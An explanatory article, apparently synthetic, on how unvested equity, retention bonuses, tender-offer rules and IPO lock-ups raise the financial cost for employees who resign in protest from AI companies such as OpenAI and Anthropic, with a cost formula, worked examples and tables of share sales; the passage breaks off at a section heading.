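# Unvested equity and retention grants as a cost of resigning in protest from AI companies

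## How stock pay is earned, and what a resignation forfeits

Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), pay their staff partly in salary and partly in company stock. Much of a researcher's pay is stock, which arrives in instalments over several years. Employees who leave early give up the instalments they have not yet received. While the company stays private, they may also be unable to find a buyer for the stock they have already received.

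Terms like these are ordinary in the technology industry. They matter more than usual at AI companies because some of the people who know most about the technology's risks work there, and a number of them have left over safety and publicly explained why. Such a resignation can cost the employee several million dollars, but without it outsiders would rarely learn that someone with inside knowledge is worried.

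The economist Albert Hirschman used "exit" to mean leaving an organisation whose actions one objects to, and "voice" to mean trying to change it from within. Stock that an employee earns only by staying makes exit more expensive. It can also make voice riskier, because employees lose their unvested stock if the company dismisses them.

### Grants, schedules and cliffs

Stock pay begins with a grant, in which the company promises an employee shares, or rights to shares, on stated conditions. The employee earns them through vesting, which at startups nearly always depends on time spent working for the company. Vesting works slightly differently for each type of award, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). If the employee holds actual shares from the start, the company has the right to buy back any that have not vested. An employee with options gains the right to buy more shares at each vesting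 date.

The market standard is a four-year vesting schedule with a one-year cliff. Nothing vests before the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant vests at once. After that, one forty-eighth vests each month. According to *Vesting* (2026), a guide from Carta, whose software keeps ownership records for startups, nearly 70% of employee grants have a cliff, and at least 95% of all cliffs fall at one year.

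According to Carta, the cliff exists to stop a company from giving ownership to someone who leaves before contributing much. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, calls it a retention mechanism that technology startups have used for decades. Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that OpenAI has dropped its own cliff.

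Unvested equity normally goes back to the company when an employee leaves, and the company can grant it again to a later hire. A grant agreement may contain an acceleration clause, under which unvested stock vests early. The most common trigger is a sale of the company, and most such clauses also require that the employee be dismissed without cause. Resigning on principle does not trigger acceleration under either version.

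Few employees hold only one grant for long, because companies give top-up grants to existing staff. Each grant vests on its own schedule. In an example from Carta, an employee who receives a four-year grant in 2025 and another in 2027 is not fully vested until 2031. Someone who gets such a top-up every two years therefore always has unvested stock to lose by resigning. The amount falls each month as stock vests and rises again with each new grant.

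A retention grant is extra cash or stock that existing employees receive only if they are still at the company on set dates. It can work much like a top-up that vests over time. The main difference is that the company makes it to stop people from leaving, often when competitors are trying to hire them.

### Share units and options

A restricted stock unit (RSU) turns into a share once the employee has met its conditions, and the employee pays nothing for it. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, which the company bases on the share's fair value at the time of the grant. If the share price then falls by half, an RSU keeps half its value, but the option isn't worth exercising because its exercise price is above the market price. If the share price rises tenfold, both become very valuable. Under its earlier corporate structure, OpenAI instead gave staff profit participation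 units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares.

Leaving also affects options that have already vested, because a former employee has a limited time to exercise them. Carta says this period has historically been 90 days at many companies, though many now allow longer. Within that time, the person must pay the exercise price, and possibly tax, to own shares that may have no buyer.

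Some stock awards require more than time worked. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most of Anthropic's RSUs require both four years of service and for the registration statement for the company's stock market listing to take effect. An Anthropic employee could therefore work for years towards an RSU without owning any shares from it. Whether someone who left after completing the service but before the listing kept their RSUs would depend on the wording of the award.

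### Selling what has vested

Vested equity is stock the employee has earned and normally keeps after leaving. It is close to cash if the company trades on a stock exchange, but not if the company is private. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, shows that the company's stock had no public market before its initial public offering (IPO). OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

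Before a company lists its shares, staff turn stock into money mainly through tender offers, in which the company sets the terms and lets holders sell some of their stock to approved buyers or back to the company. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at the price investors had paid in the latest funding round, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic completed a much larger offer in April 2026, for almost 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Former employees could again take part. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, called tenders "just a release valve" and put the amount that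 OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion.

Employees also can't sell all their stock as soon as a company goes public. Under a lock-up, they and other holders agree not to sell for a period after the listing, to keep a flood of shares from pushing the price down. Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share in November 2026, and its lock-up opens in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the same early release dates apply to current and former employees. On the first day of trading, each of them could sell at most a tenth of their stock. Once Anthropic has published its 2026 results, they may sell a further 35% at most. After that, most of the staff will have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many of them must wait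 60 days between making the plan and selling, twice the legal minimum it cites.

### What exactly a leaver loses

People often use "losing equity" to describe three losses from resigning, which differ a good deal in how fair they are and how much they should weigh on someone deciding whether to go.

**Stock for work already done.** An employee who leaves before the cliff gets no stock for months of work, quite possibly done at a salary that looked acceptable only because stock came with it. After the cliff, this loss shrinks to the stock built up since the last vesting date, which is at most a month's worth with monthly vesting and three months' worth with quarterly vesting. The company legally owes nothing for this work, because the employee agreed that the stock would vest only on certain dates. But the employee has already done the work that the stock was meant to pay for, and a new employer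 has no reason to pay for it.

**Stock for future work.** After the cliff, by far the largest part of what an employee forfeits by resigning is usually stock that would have vested in return for future work. Had Anthropic completed its listing on June 30, 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of RSU cost up to that date, with $23.7 billion still to be recognised over an average of about 2.1 years. These figures are accounting charges, not market values, but their proportion suggests that most of the promised units are for work employees have not yet done.

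People outside AI also face this loss. 聯合新聞網's *AI像超強颶風 吹翻科技巨頭的留才金招牌*, a Taiwanese article on stock pay at the big American technology companies, describes a product designer who gave up the unvested quarter of her Apple stock when she left after almost four years to run her own business. It also describes a Google employee who felt held back by what the industry calls golden handcuffs while considering a run for Congress, but who left anyway and lost the election.

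An employee who resigns keeps their vested stock but may depend on the company for a chance to sell it. How much this costs them varies widely. At Anthropic the cost so far appears to be small, since former employees could join both tender offers and share the early lock-up dates with current staff. Former employees are much worse off at a private company that excludes them from its tender offers, because they don't know when they will be able to sell. Someone who resigns to criticise the company will have to rely on its goodwill or its contracts for as long as the stock has no open market.

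### A formula for the cost

One can put the pieces together as follows:

**Cost of leaving = U + R + D − N**

- **U** is the employee's unvested stock at today's share price. For options, it is today's price minus the exercise price, multiplied by the number of unvested options.
- **R** is retention money that the company has promised and not yet paid.
- **D** is the discount on vested stock that the employee cannot sell, meaning the gap between its value on paper and what the holder would accept for it in cash today.
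- **N** is what the next job pays over the same period, that is, over the months in which the unvested stock would have vested.

D should include only the additional discount on vested stock that comes from leaving, because an employee who stays may also have no buyer for it. Exclusion from the next tender offer would count, and so would a 90-day deadline for exercising options. The left-hand terms contain stock and retention money but no salary, so N should be the new employer's stock and bonuses plus the new salary minus the old one.

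The formula also assumes that the employee would otherwise have stayed until everything vested. Someone who was going to leave in six months anyway should count only six months of vesting in U. All the figures are before tax and assume that the share price stays at today's level, though an AI company's share price could easily rise or fall a lot.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a researcher joins an AI company and receives RSUs worth $4 million at the grant price. They vest monthly over 48 months with a 12-month cliff, so the researcher earns about $83,000 of stock a month, or $1 million a year. There is no retention grant, and the researcher could sell vested stock as easily after leaving as before, so R and D are both zero. The next employer pays the same salary and also grants stock at $1 million a year.

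Suppose the researcher resigns in month 11. Nothing has vested, so the researcher forfeits the whole $4 million. About $917,000 of that was for the eleven months already worked. The other $3.08 million was for the next 37 months, when the new job will pay the same amount in stock, provided the researcher stays there past any cliff. Resigning therefore costs the researcher about $917,000. If the researcher had stayed one more month, $1 million would have vested.

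Now suppose the researcher resigns in month 30. At the grant price, $2.5 million of stock has vested, and the researcher forfeits the remaining 18 instalments, worth $1.5 million. The next job pays $1.5 million in stock over the same 18 months, so the net cost is zero. But if the share price has tripled since the grant, the forfeited instalments are worth $4.5 million, the next job still pays $1.5 million, and the researcher is $3 million worse off.

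| When the researcher leaves | Lost stock for past work | Lost stock for future work | Stock from the next job | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 11, share price unchanged | $917,000 | $3.08 million | $3.08 million | $917,000 |
| Month 30, share price unchanged | $0 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $0 |
| Month 30, share price tripled | $0 | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |

With the price tripled, an employee earns $250,000 of stock for each further month at the company, against $83,000 elsewhere. A researcher who has decided to resign over safety gains about $167,000 by waiting a month, and might then find reasons to keep waiting.

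The change would be proportionally larger with options. If the company had granted options over $4 million worth of shares, the gain on the 18 unvested instalments would be zero at the grant price and $3 million after the share price tripled.

### Is unvested stock anything more than future pay?

A sceptic could argue that most of this is not a real loss, because unvested stock, apart from the part lost under a cliff, is pay for work the employee has not done. A nurse who resigns also does not receive next year's salary, and no one says that the hospital made her forfeit it. On this view, an AI researcher who leaves behind $4.5 million in unvested stock faces no penalty under the contract. She has stopped working for an employer that pays very well, and her choice seems like a sacrifice only because the sum is large.

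Much of that is right, which is why the formula subtracts N, and why the researcher who leaves in month 30 with the share price unchanged loses nothing on balance. Reports that a departing employee "gave up" millions usually give U alone, which exaggerates the cost.

The objection leaves out the part of U above what other employers would pay. The nurse can expect roughly the same salary at another hospital. The researcher in the example earns $3 million a year in stock for work that other employers would pay $1 million a year for, and can keep earning it only by staying. The $2 million difference is a real cost of resigning.

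The excess comes from the way companies write grants. A company sets the number of shares on the day it makes a grant, and the grant's value then follows the share price. A new employer decides how much money to offer and converts that amount into shares at the current price. Every rise in the old company's stock after the grant widens the gap between what an employee would earn by staying and by leaving, without anyone at the company deciding to make leaving more expensive.

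At AI companies the gap has become very large. Employees who sold in Anthropic's tender offer in April 2026 received $25.91 a share, and the IPO price in November was more than three times that, so the tripling in the example actually took about seven months. The rise was far steeper for people who joined earlier. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, the options that Anthropic granted in 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30. The same article puts the paper gains on all of Anthropic's outstanding options at $119 billion as of September 30, 2026. About $73 billion of that had vested, leaving about $46 billion unvested at a company with some 5,300 employees. Anthropic has not disclosed how the holdings are divided among employees, but early staff surely have much more than recent hires, many of whom may have no options at all.

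The gap can also close or reverse. If the share price in the example had halved, the researcher leaving in month 30 would give up $750,000 and receive $1.5 million elsewhere. This is one situation in which a company might offer retention grants.

Competing offers can rise as well. In June 2026 two researchers on Google's Gemini models, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were leaving for Anthropic. 凤凰网's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, argues that money is the simplest explanation for departures like theirs, because Google's stock could rise only by a limited and fairly predictable amount, while stock in a company about to go public might multiply in value. For someone who can move to such a company, N may be larger than everything on the other side of the formula.

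That option is less open to a person who resigns in protest. Someone who objects to one company's conduct may be able to join a competitor, but joining another AI company makes little sense for someone who objects to the race to build more powerful AI. Their next job may be at a university or a non-profit that pays no stock. In the example, N would then be zero, and leaving in month 30 after the tripling would cost the full $4.5 million, before any cut in salary. Employees with the broadest objections therefore tend to lose the most money by resigning.

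Researchers who resign may also find the loss easier to afford because they keep their vested stock. In the same example, the 30 vested instalments are worth $7.5 million after the tripling. The Taiwanese article makes a similar point about the large technology companies, where years of stock gains had left some employees secure enough to leave when they wanted to. But only vested stock that the employee can sell provides this security. A researcher in month 11 of a grant with a cliff has none, and one at a private company between tender offers may hold $7.5 million in vested stock without being able to sell it to pay rent.

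## OpenAI's pay changes of 2025: no waiting period for new staff, large bonuses for staying

In 2025 OpenAI ended the waiting period before new employees' stock starts to vest, which made it cheaper for them to leave early. It also promised about a thousand existing employees a bonus paid in instalments over two years, which made it more expensive for them to leave.

### The end of the cliff

In April 2025 OpenAI cut the wait before new employees' stock begins to vest from the standard twelve months to six. In December Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff that the six-month wait was ending too. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company wanted new employees to take risks without worrying that they might be out of a job before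 any stock had vested, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires*.

OpenAI ended only the wait before new staff receive the first instalment of their equity grant. They still don't own the whole grant on arrival, although the phrase "end equity vesting period" could suggest that they do.

Without the cliff, a new hire can now leave after a few months with a lot of stock. Walker, who analyses startup pay at Carta, thinks OpenAI accepted this risk because missing out on a good researcher would hurt it more. He adds that OpenAI's stock is much easier to sell than an ordinary startup's, and he doubts that most startups will copy the move.

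xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, made a similar change in the summer of 2025. It was having trouble hiring. HR Grapevine reports that managers found it increasingly hard to persuade candidates even to interview, and that antisemitic posts by Grok and the launch of an animated chatbot called Ani had made recruiting harder. The company quietly shortened the wait for new hires during the third quarter, though the new length has not come out. People involved in hiring said that recruits accepted xAI's offers more often afterwards. xAI may have changed other things at the same time, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that candidates think about losing their stock early when they choose a job.

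### What an early leaver now keeps

The researcher in the earlier example had $4 million of stock vesting over 48 months, or about $83,000 a month. For each version of OpenAI's policy, the table shows how much stock for work already done the researcher would lose by resigning. It assumes monthly vesting after any cliff and a constant share price.

| Resigns after | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
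|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $417,000 | $417,000 | $0 |
| 11 months | $917,000 | $0 | $0 |

The April cut therefore helped people who left in the second half of their first year. Someone who left after five months gained nothing until December.

OpenAI was growing so fast that first-year employees made up a large part of its workforce. The roughly 1,000 people who received bonuses in August 2025 were about a third of its full-time staff, which implies a total of about 3,000. By the end of the year, the Wall Street Journal reported about 4,000. If both figures are right, at least a quarter of the staff had been there for less than five months. The reports describe the December change as one for new hires, but don't specify whether people already partway through their six months had to finish them.

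Simo's reason was about dismissal, which matters to employees who want to object from within. Suppose a researcher tells managers in month five that a model is unsafe to release, and the company fires them for it. Without a cliff they keep $417,000 in stock, instead of the nothing they would have under a six-month cliff. Simo may well have been thinking of ambitious projects that fail, but the change protects this researcher too. The protection is limited, because the researcher still loses the other $3.58 million of the grant, which was to vest over the next 43 months.

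### The August 2025 bonuses

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the bonuses to staff in a Slack message the day before the company launched GPT-5. He called them a "special one-time award" and gave "movement in the market" for AI talent as the reason (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*). They went to researchers and software engineers in several parts of the company, including applied engineering, scaling and safety, so some of the people most likely to resign over safety were in a group that received them.

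The most detailed account of the bonus terms is a report from The Verge, based on unnamed sources and reposted on Digitpatrox. About 1,000 employees qualified, and the amount depended on role and seniority. The most sought-after researchers were to receive mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay the bonuses quarterly for two years, and each employee could choose cash, OpenAI stock or a mix. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* gives the same number of recipients and amounts.

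These reports conflict with a claim, which spread online, that every OpenAI employee got $1.5 million. Two-thirds of the staff received nothing from the award, the largest bonuses were well above $1.5 million, and the average engineer's was well below it.

A few months later, the same figure appeared as OpenAI's average stock-based pay per employee for 2025. The average was about $1.5 million, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. It is the company's expected $6 billion of stock pay for the year divided among roughly 4,000 people. It covers all stock pay, most of which is unrelated to the August award.

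It is less clear how much OpenAI has paid. The August reports described a plan. By the end of the year the Journal reported that OpenAI had awarded the bonuses, some worth millions, but on a quarterly schedule employees could have received only the first one or two instalments by then. None of these reports covers the later payments.

They also leave out what happens to the remaining instalments when someone resigns. Jacobs calls the awards retention bonuses in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, and spreading them over two years would do little to keep staff if people who left still received them. Someone who resigns probably loses the unpaid part, as with the retention grants described earlier, but the award documents could contain exceptions.

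### What the bonus adds to the cost of leaving

If a hypothetical bonus of $1.5 million were paid in eight equal quarterly payments of $187,500, an employee who resigned after three payments would have received $562,500 and would forfeit $937,500. An employee who resigned after seven would forfeit only the last $187,500.

Retention bonuses enter the formula for the cost of leaving as R. The researcher who left in month 30 with the share price unchanged lost nothing on balance. If five bonus payments were still due, the same resignation would cost $937,500, unless the next employer covered them.

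Unlike unvested stock, a bonus taken in cash doesn't rise in value with the share price. The value of a bonus taken in stock depends on when OpenAI sets the number of shares. If it converts each instalment into shares at the price on the day it pays, the five remaining payments are still worth $937,500. If it fixed the number of shares at the start, they could be worth much more. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in the autumn of 2025 to $852 billion by August 2026, according to *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026), which covers a company buyback of staff shares. If the share price had risen in the same proportion, five payments fixed at the lower valuation would have come to about $1.6 million.

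### Who bears the cost

Ending the cliff lowers the cost of resigning and the bonuses raise it, but they mostly affect different people. A new employee with the $4 million grant no longer risks losing up to about $500,000 by resigning in the first six months. An established employee with the hypothetical bonus stood to lose an extra $1.5 million by resigning in August 2025, an amount that falls to zero by about the summer of 2027.

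How much an employee loses by giving up the bonus also depends on where they are going. OpenAI made the awards after Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had hired more than 20 of its employees, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Meta was offering some senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with such an offer would hardly notice losing $937,500, and Meta could easily cover it. A safety researcher who leaves for a university bears the whole loss, as with unvested stock. OpenAI introduced the bonuses to stop competitors from hiring its staff, but forfeiting one is hardest on people who leave without a competitor's offer.

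But an employee who has taken three payments in cash has $562,500 before tax to fall back on after resigning. After the last payment, the bonus will no longer be a reason to stay and may make some protest resignations easier to afford.

### The reasons the companies gave

Altman said the bonuses were a response to the market for AI talent. Simo said ending the cliff was meant to encourage risk-taking, but Nusca and Walker both saw it as a move in the competition for staff. xAI shortened its waiting period when it was struggling to recruit, and did not comment on the change. Nothing in the coverage shows that either company meant to deter employees from resigning in protest.

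The circumstances fit the official reasons. The bonuses came soon after Meta's hiring campaign and went to product engineers as well as safety staff. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's generosity with stock appeared to be aimed at retention. If OpenAI had wanted to trap its critics, it would also have had little reason to drop the vesting cliff, which is the harshest penalty for leaving early.

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's reasons for the pay changes comes from executives' messages to staff, and an executive who wanted to discourage protest would be unlikely to say so in a company-wide message. But OpenAI's actions can be explained without that motive, and their effect on an employee who is thinking of resigning is the same whatever the motive was.

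### Vesting terms at five companies

Companies rarely publish their grant agreements, so most of what is known about vesting terms comes from press reports and stock market filings. Some terms missing from these sources may appear in company filings or job offers. The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Company | What the sources report | Date | Source | Not stated there |
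|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cliff cut from twelve months to six, then ended for new hires | April and December 2025 | HR Grapevine; Bloomberg Law; Nusca | Length of the full schedule; how often stock vests |
| Anthropic | Most RSUs require four years' service and an effective registration statement for the listing | 2026 filing | NDTV Profit | Length of any cliff |
| xAI | Shorter wait for new hires | Third quarter of 2025 | HR Grapevine | New length; terms since the merger with SpaceX |
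| Google DeepMind | No vesting terms; Google offers some packages worth $100 million or more | December 2025 | HR Grapevine | Cliff and schedule |
| Meta | No vesting terms; packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for some senior hires | 2025 | NDTV Profit | Cliff and schedule |

OpenAI's terms may also differ between employees. Its hiring materials mention RSUs and options but set out no standard award, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a guide for staff who hold the company's stock. The guide's general example of vesting has a one-year cliff, which a new hire at OpenAI should no longer expect.

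Unlike the other companies, Google and Meta were publicly traded throughout this period, so their former employees could sell vested stock without waiting for a tender offer.

The length of Anthropic's vesting cliff is missing, and it would matter to many people. The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* puts the company's staff at about 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, so more than four-fifths had joined in the previous 21 months. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, left before his equity had vested.

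### Changes during 2026

The largest documented change in vesting terms in 2026 came with Anthropic's stock market listing in November. Once the registration statement took effect, vesting of most of the company's RSUs depended only on service, so someone considering resignation no longer had to wonder whether a listing would happen. Anthropic had also approved further RSU grants after June 30, according to NDTV Profit. Its stock pay expense had already risen to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, from $286 million in the first half of 2025.

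Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, days before two more xAI founders resigned. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) reported that half of the founding team had left by then. One of the two was Jimmy Ba, who led AI safety at xAI, but his departure appeared friendly and he said he would stay close to the team. SpaceX's listing in June created an open market for its shares, but it does not determine how long xAI staff must now work before their stock vests.

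OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from its staff in August 2026. Employees could sell some of the stock they had earned, but the vesting schedule for the rest did not change. The company had also set aside an employee stock pool worth about a tenth of the company, or roughly $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program*. With the shares already allocated, the pool brought the employees' stake to about 26%.

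News coverage of OpenAI and xAI in 2026 has reported no new retention award like the one of August 2025. There may still have been one, because a private company can promise money to a few valued people without announcing it. Reporters learned of the 2025 award after Altman had announced it to staff on Slack.

OpenAI may also have less need for special awards, because ordinary stock grants can serve the same purpose. In the summer of 2025 it told investors that it expected stock-based pay to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030. That would take it from $6 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2030. Some technology investors have privately complained that such high stock pay at AI startups reduces their returns. For employees it means larger grants, and so more unvested stock to lose if they resign.

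## Vested stock that cannot be sold: tender offers, lock-ups and Andrew Ho's OpenAI shares

Larger stock grants also leave employees with more vested stock, and at a private company they may have no way to sell it. When Andrew Ho, a researcher at OpenAI, left in July 2026 after eight months, he had about $700,000 in vested shares that he could not legally sell until after the company's IPO and the lock-up that would follow, according to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026).

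Ho left to start a company that will sell training data to AI developers, not in protest. But a researcher who resigned over safety after eight months would probably hold the same kind of shares under the same restrictions.

### What the restriction cost Ho

Ho has these shares only because OpenAI had shortened its vesting cliff. He joined around the end of November 2025, when new staff waited six months for their first stock. Under the older twelve-month rule, he would have left with none. His $700,000 is about $87,500 for each month he worked, close to the $83,000 in the earlier example.

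Ho's shares were worth less to him than their $700,000 valuation. The morning after he announced his departure, he advised his former colleagues on X to sell in tender offers if they were eligible. He thought OpenAI's valuation was unlikely to double after a listing but could plausibly fall by half, which would cut the value of his shares to $350,000. He also said the shares made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Someone in that position would accept well under $700,000 in cash today, and the difference is D in the formula for the cost of leaving.

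But very little of Ho's discount came from resigning. OpenAI staff who sold shares in October 2025 had to have reached a two-year mark, according to Keegan's *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each*. If OpenAI still applied that rule, Ho could not have sold anything before late 2027 even if he had stayed, and OpenAI expects to be public by then. Resigning did end his OpenAI salary, which would have made it easier to hold stock he could not sell, and he had moved to a day-old startup with no name.

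### How a tender offer works

The company sets the terms of a tender offer, and the price is usually the one investors paid in the latest funding round. Holders have until a deadline to say how many shares they want to sell. If they offer more than the buyer will take, the company's rules determine whose shares are sold first. Anyone with shares left over has to wait for the next offer.

OpenAI completed tender offers in February 2024, at the end of 2024, in October 2025 and in August 2026, or about one every ten months. Holders could not have counted on that schedule, since the first of these offers was originally due in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

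SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought the shares in the second offer at $210 each. CNBC put the offer at about $1.5 billion and reported that staff had until December 24 to decide. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Employees Could Become Multimillionaires Next Week* put it at up to $1.6 billion, with a limit of $10 million for each current employee. At that limit, 160 sellers would have filled the offer, so the rules on who could sell first mattered.

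OpenAI's August 2026 buyback involved no outside investors, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026). It closed less than two weeks after Ho left. Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO* reported that the buyback was open to current and former employees, so resigning would not by itself have excluded him.

### Terms for former employees

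OpenAI used to treat former employees less favourably in share sales. Its rules let the company decide who could take part, and many shareholders worried about whether they could cash out stock worth millions, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. OpenAI also threatened, in documents it gave departing staff, to bar them from future sales.

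After public criticism, OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would participate equally in its annual offers. But in the SoftBank offer six months later, current employees had priority if holders wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy. Everyone, including former staff, could sell at least $2 million. A former employee with $1 million in stock was therefore at no disadvantage for having left, while one with $10 million might have had to keep $8 million of it.

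A company can also give former employees better terms than current ones. When SoftBank bought shares in the ride-hailing company Uber, current employees could sell up to half of theirs, but former employees had no such limit, according to Saitto, Lee and Efrati. A company has some reason to do this, because a cap keeps current employees' money invested in its success, and former employees no longer work there.

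Anthropic lowered the length of service required to sell shares from two years in its 2025 buyback to one year in the offer that began in February 2026. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*, and the later offer valued it at about $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. Someone who left after 18 months could sell only in the second offer, at a much higher price. Someone who left after eight months, as Ho did at OpenAI, could not sell in either.

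| Offer | Amount sold | Company valuation | Minimum time | Limit per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 | Not given | $86 billion | Not given | Not given | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Not given | $10 million; former staff sure of only $2 million | CNBC; Entrepreneur |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Two years | Not given | Keegan; Insider.gr |
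| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Not given | Not given | Insider.gr |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Two years | 20% of holdings, up to $2 million | The Decoder; Maginative |
| Anthropic, February to April 2026 | $4.66 billion | About $350 billion | One year | Not given | Bloomberg; IBTimes UK |

A minimum period works like a second cliff. The researcher in the earlier example has about $1.92 million of vested stock after 23 months and $2 million after 24. Under a two-year service rule, a researcher who resigned after 23 months could not sell any of it in the next tender offer, and waiting one more month would avoid this. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts years of service or years since the grant. If it counts from the grant, someone who left early would eventually become eligible.

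### Lock-ups and the two listings

After a company goes public, its former employees no longer need a tender offer to sell their shares, but they must wait until the lock-up ends. Employees often agree to this years in advance through a clause in their grant papers called a market standoff, so it can bind people who left long before the listing. Anthropic's lock-up and standoff agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that holders may still receive from options, RSUs and convertible notes, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

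Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and its shares began trading on November 19. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares that day. The seven co-founders must hold most of their stock for up to a year.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at about $97, 17.1% above the $83 issue price, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The next day they closed at $88.30. A former employee with 10,000 shares could have sold 1,000 of them on the first day. The lock-up prevented the sale of the other 9,000, which lost about $80,000 in value by the next day's close. About 1.6 billion shares come out of the lock-up in the first 76 days, which could push the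 price down further.

Former employees may find it easier than current staff to sell their shares once the lock-up ends. The coverage describes Anthropic's compulsory trading plans, which have a 60-day wait, as a rule for employees, so people who have left may be able to sell at will.

OpenAI's former staff have longer to wait. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). It had still planned to list in 2026 but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but after weak demand it now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI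 Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

If OpenAI lists in June 2027 with a six-month lock-up, Ho will have to wait until December 2027 to sell, about 17 months after he left. If OpenAI copies Anthropic's staged release, he could sell about $70,000 of stock on the first day. His shares may also be worth more than he feared. If he valued them at the August price, they would be worth about $1 million at a company valuation of $1.25 trillion, though no investor round has yet closed at that valuation.

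Altman told staff in June that progress on AI that improves itself might delay OpenAI's listing, because there could be good reasons to stay private during such a period, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. Several researchers who resigned in protest did so because they fear that kind of progress. If it comes quickly, former OpenAI employees who share their fear may have to wait longer to sell their shares.

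### Needing the company's permission to sell

Until it goes public, the company decides whether to hold a tender offer and sets the price, the minimum holding period and the order in which people may sell. Shareholders who criticise the company have to hope that it still decides each of these in their favour. Even if the company makes no threat, a former employee with $3 million in stock and no savings might keep quiet until the next sale because the rules could change.

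That worry has some basis, since OpenAI put some former employees at a disadvantage before June 2024. But the people it penalised had joined competitors, and the coverage of these six offers describes no case of either company excluding someone for public criticism. It also mentions no former employee who stayed silent to protect a sale, although anyone who did would have little reason to tell a reporter.

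OpenAI now says that it treats current and former employees equally, and it let former employees sell in 2025 and 2026, which should have weakened the effect. But it made the change by updating a document in the software it uses to manage staff shares, and nothing in the coverage suggests that it couldn't reverse it. A binding promise in each employee's contract would protect a critic better.

### Criticising a company whose stock you hold

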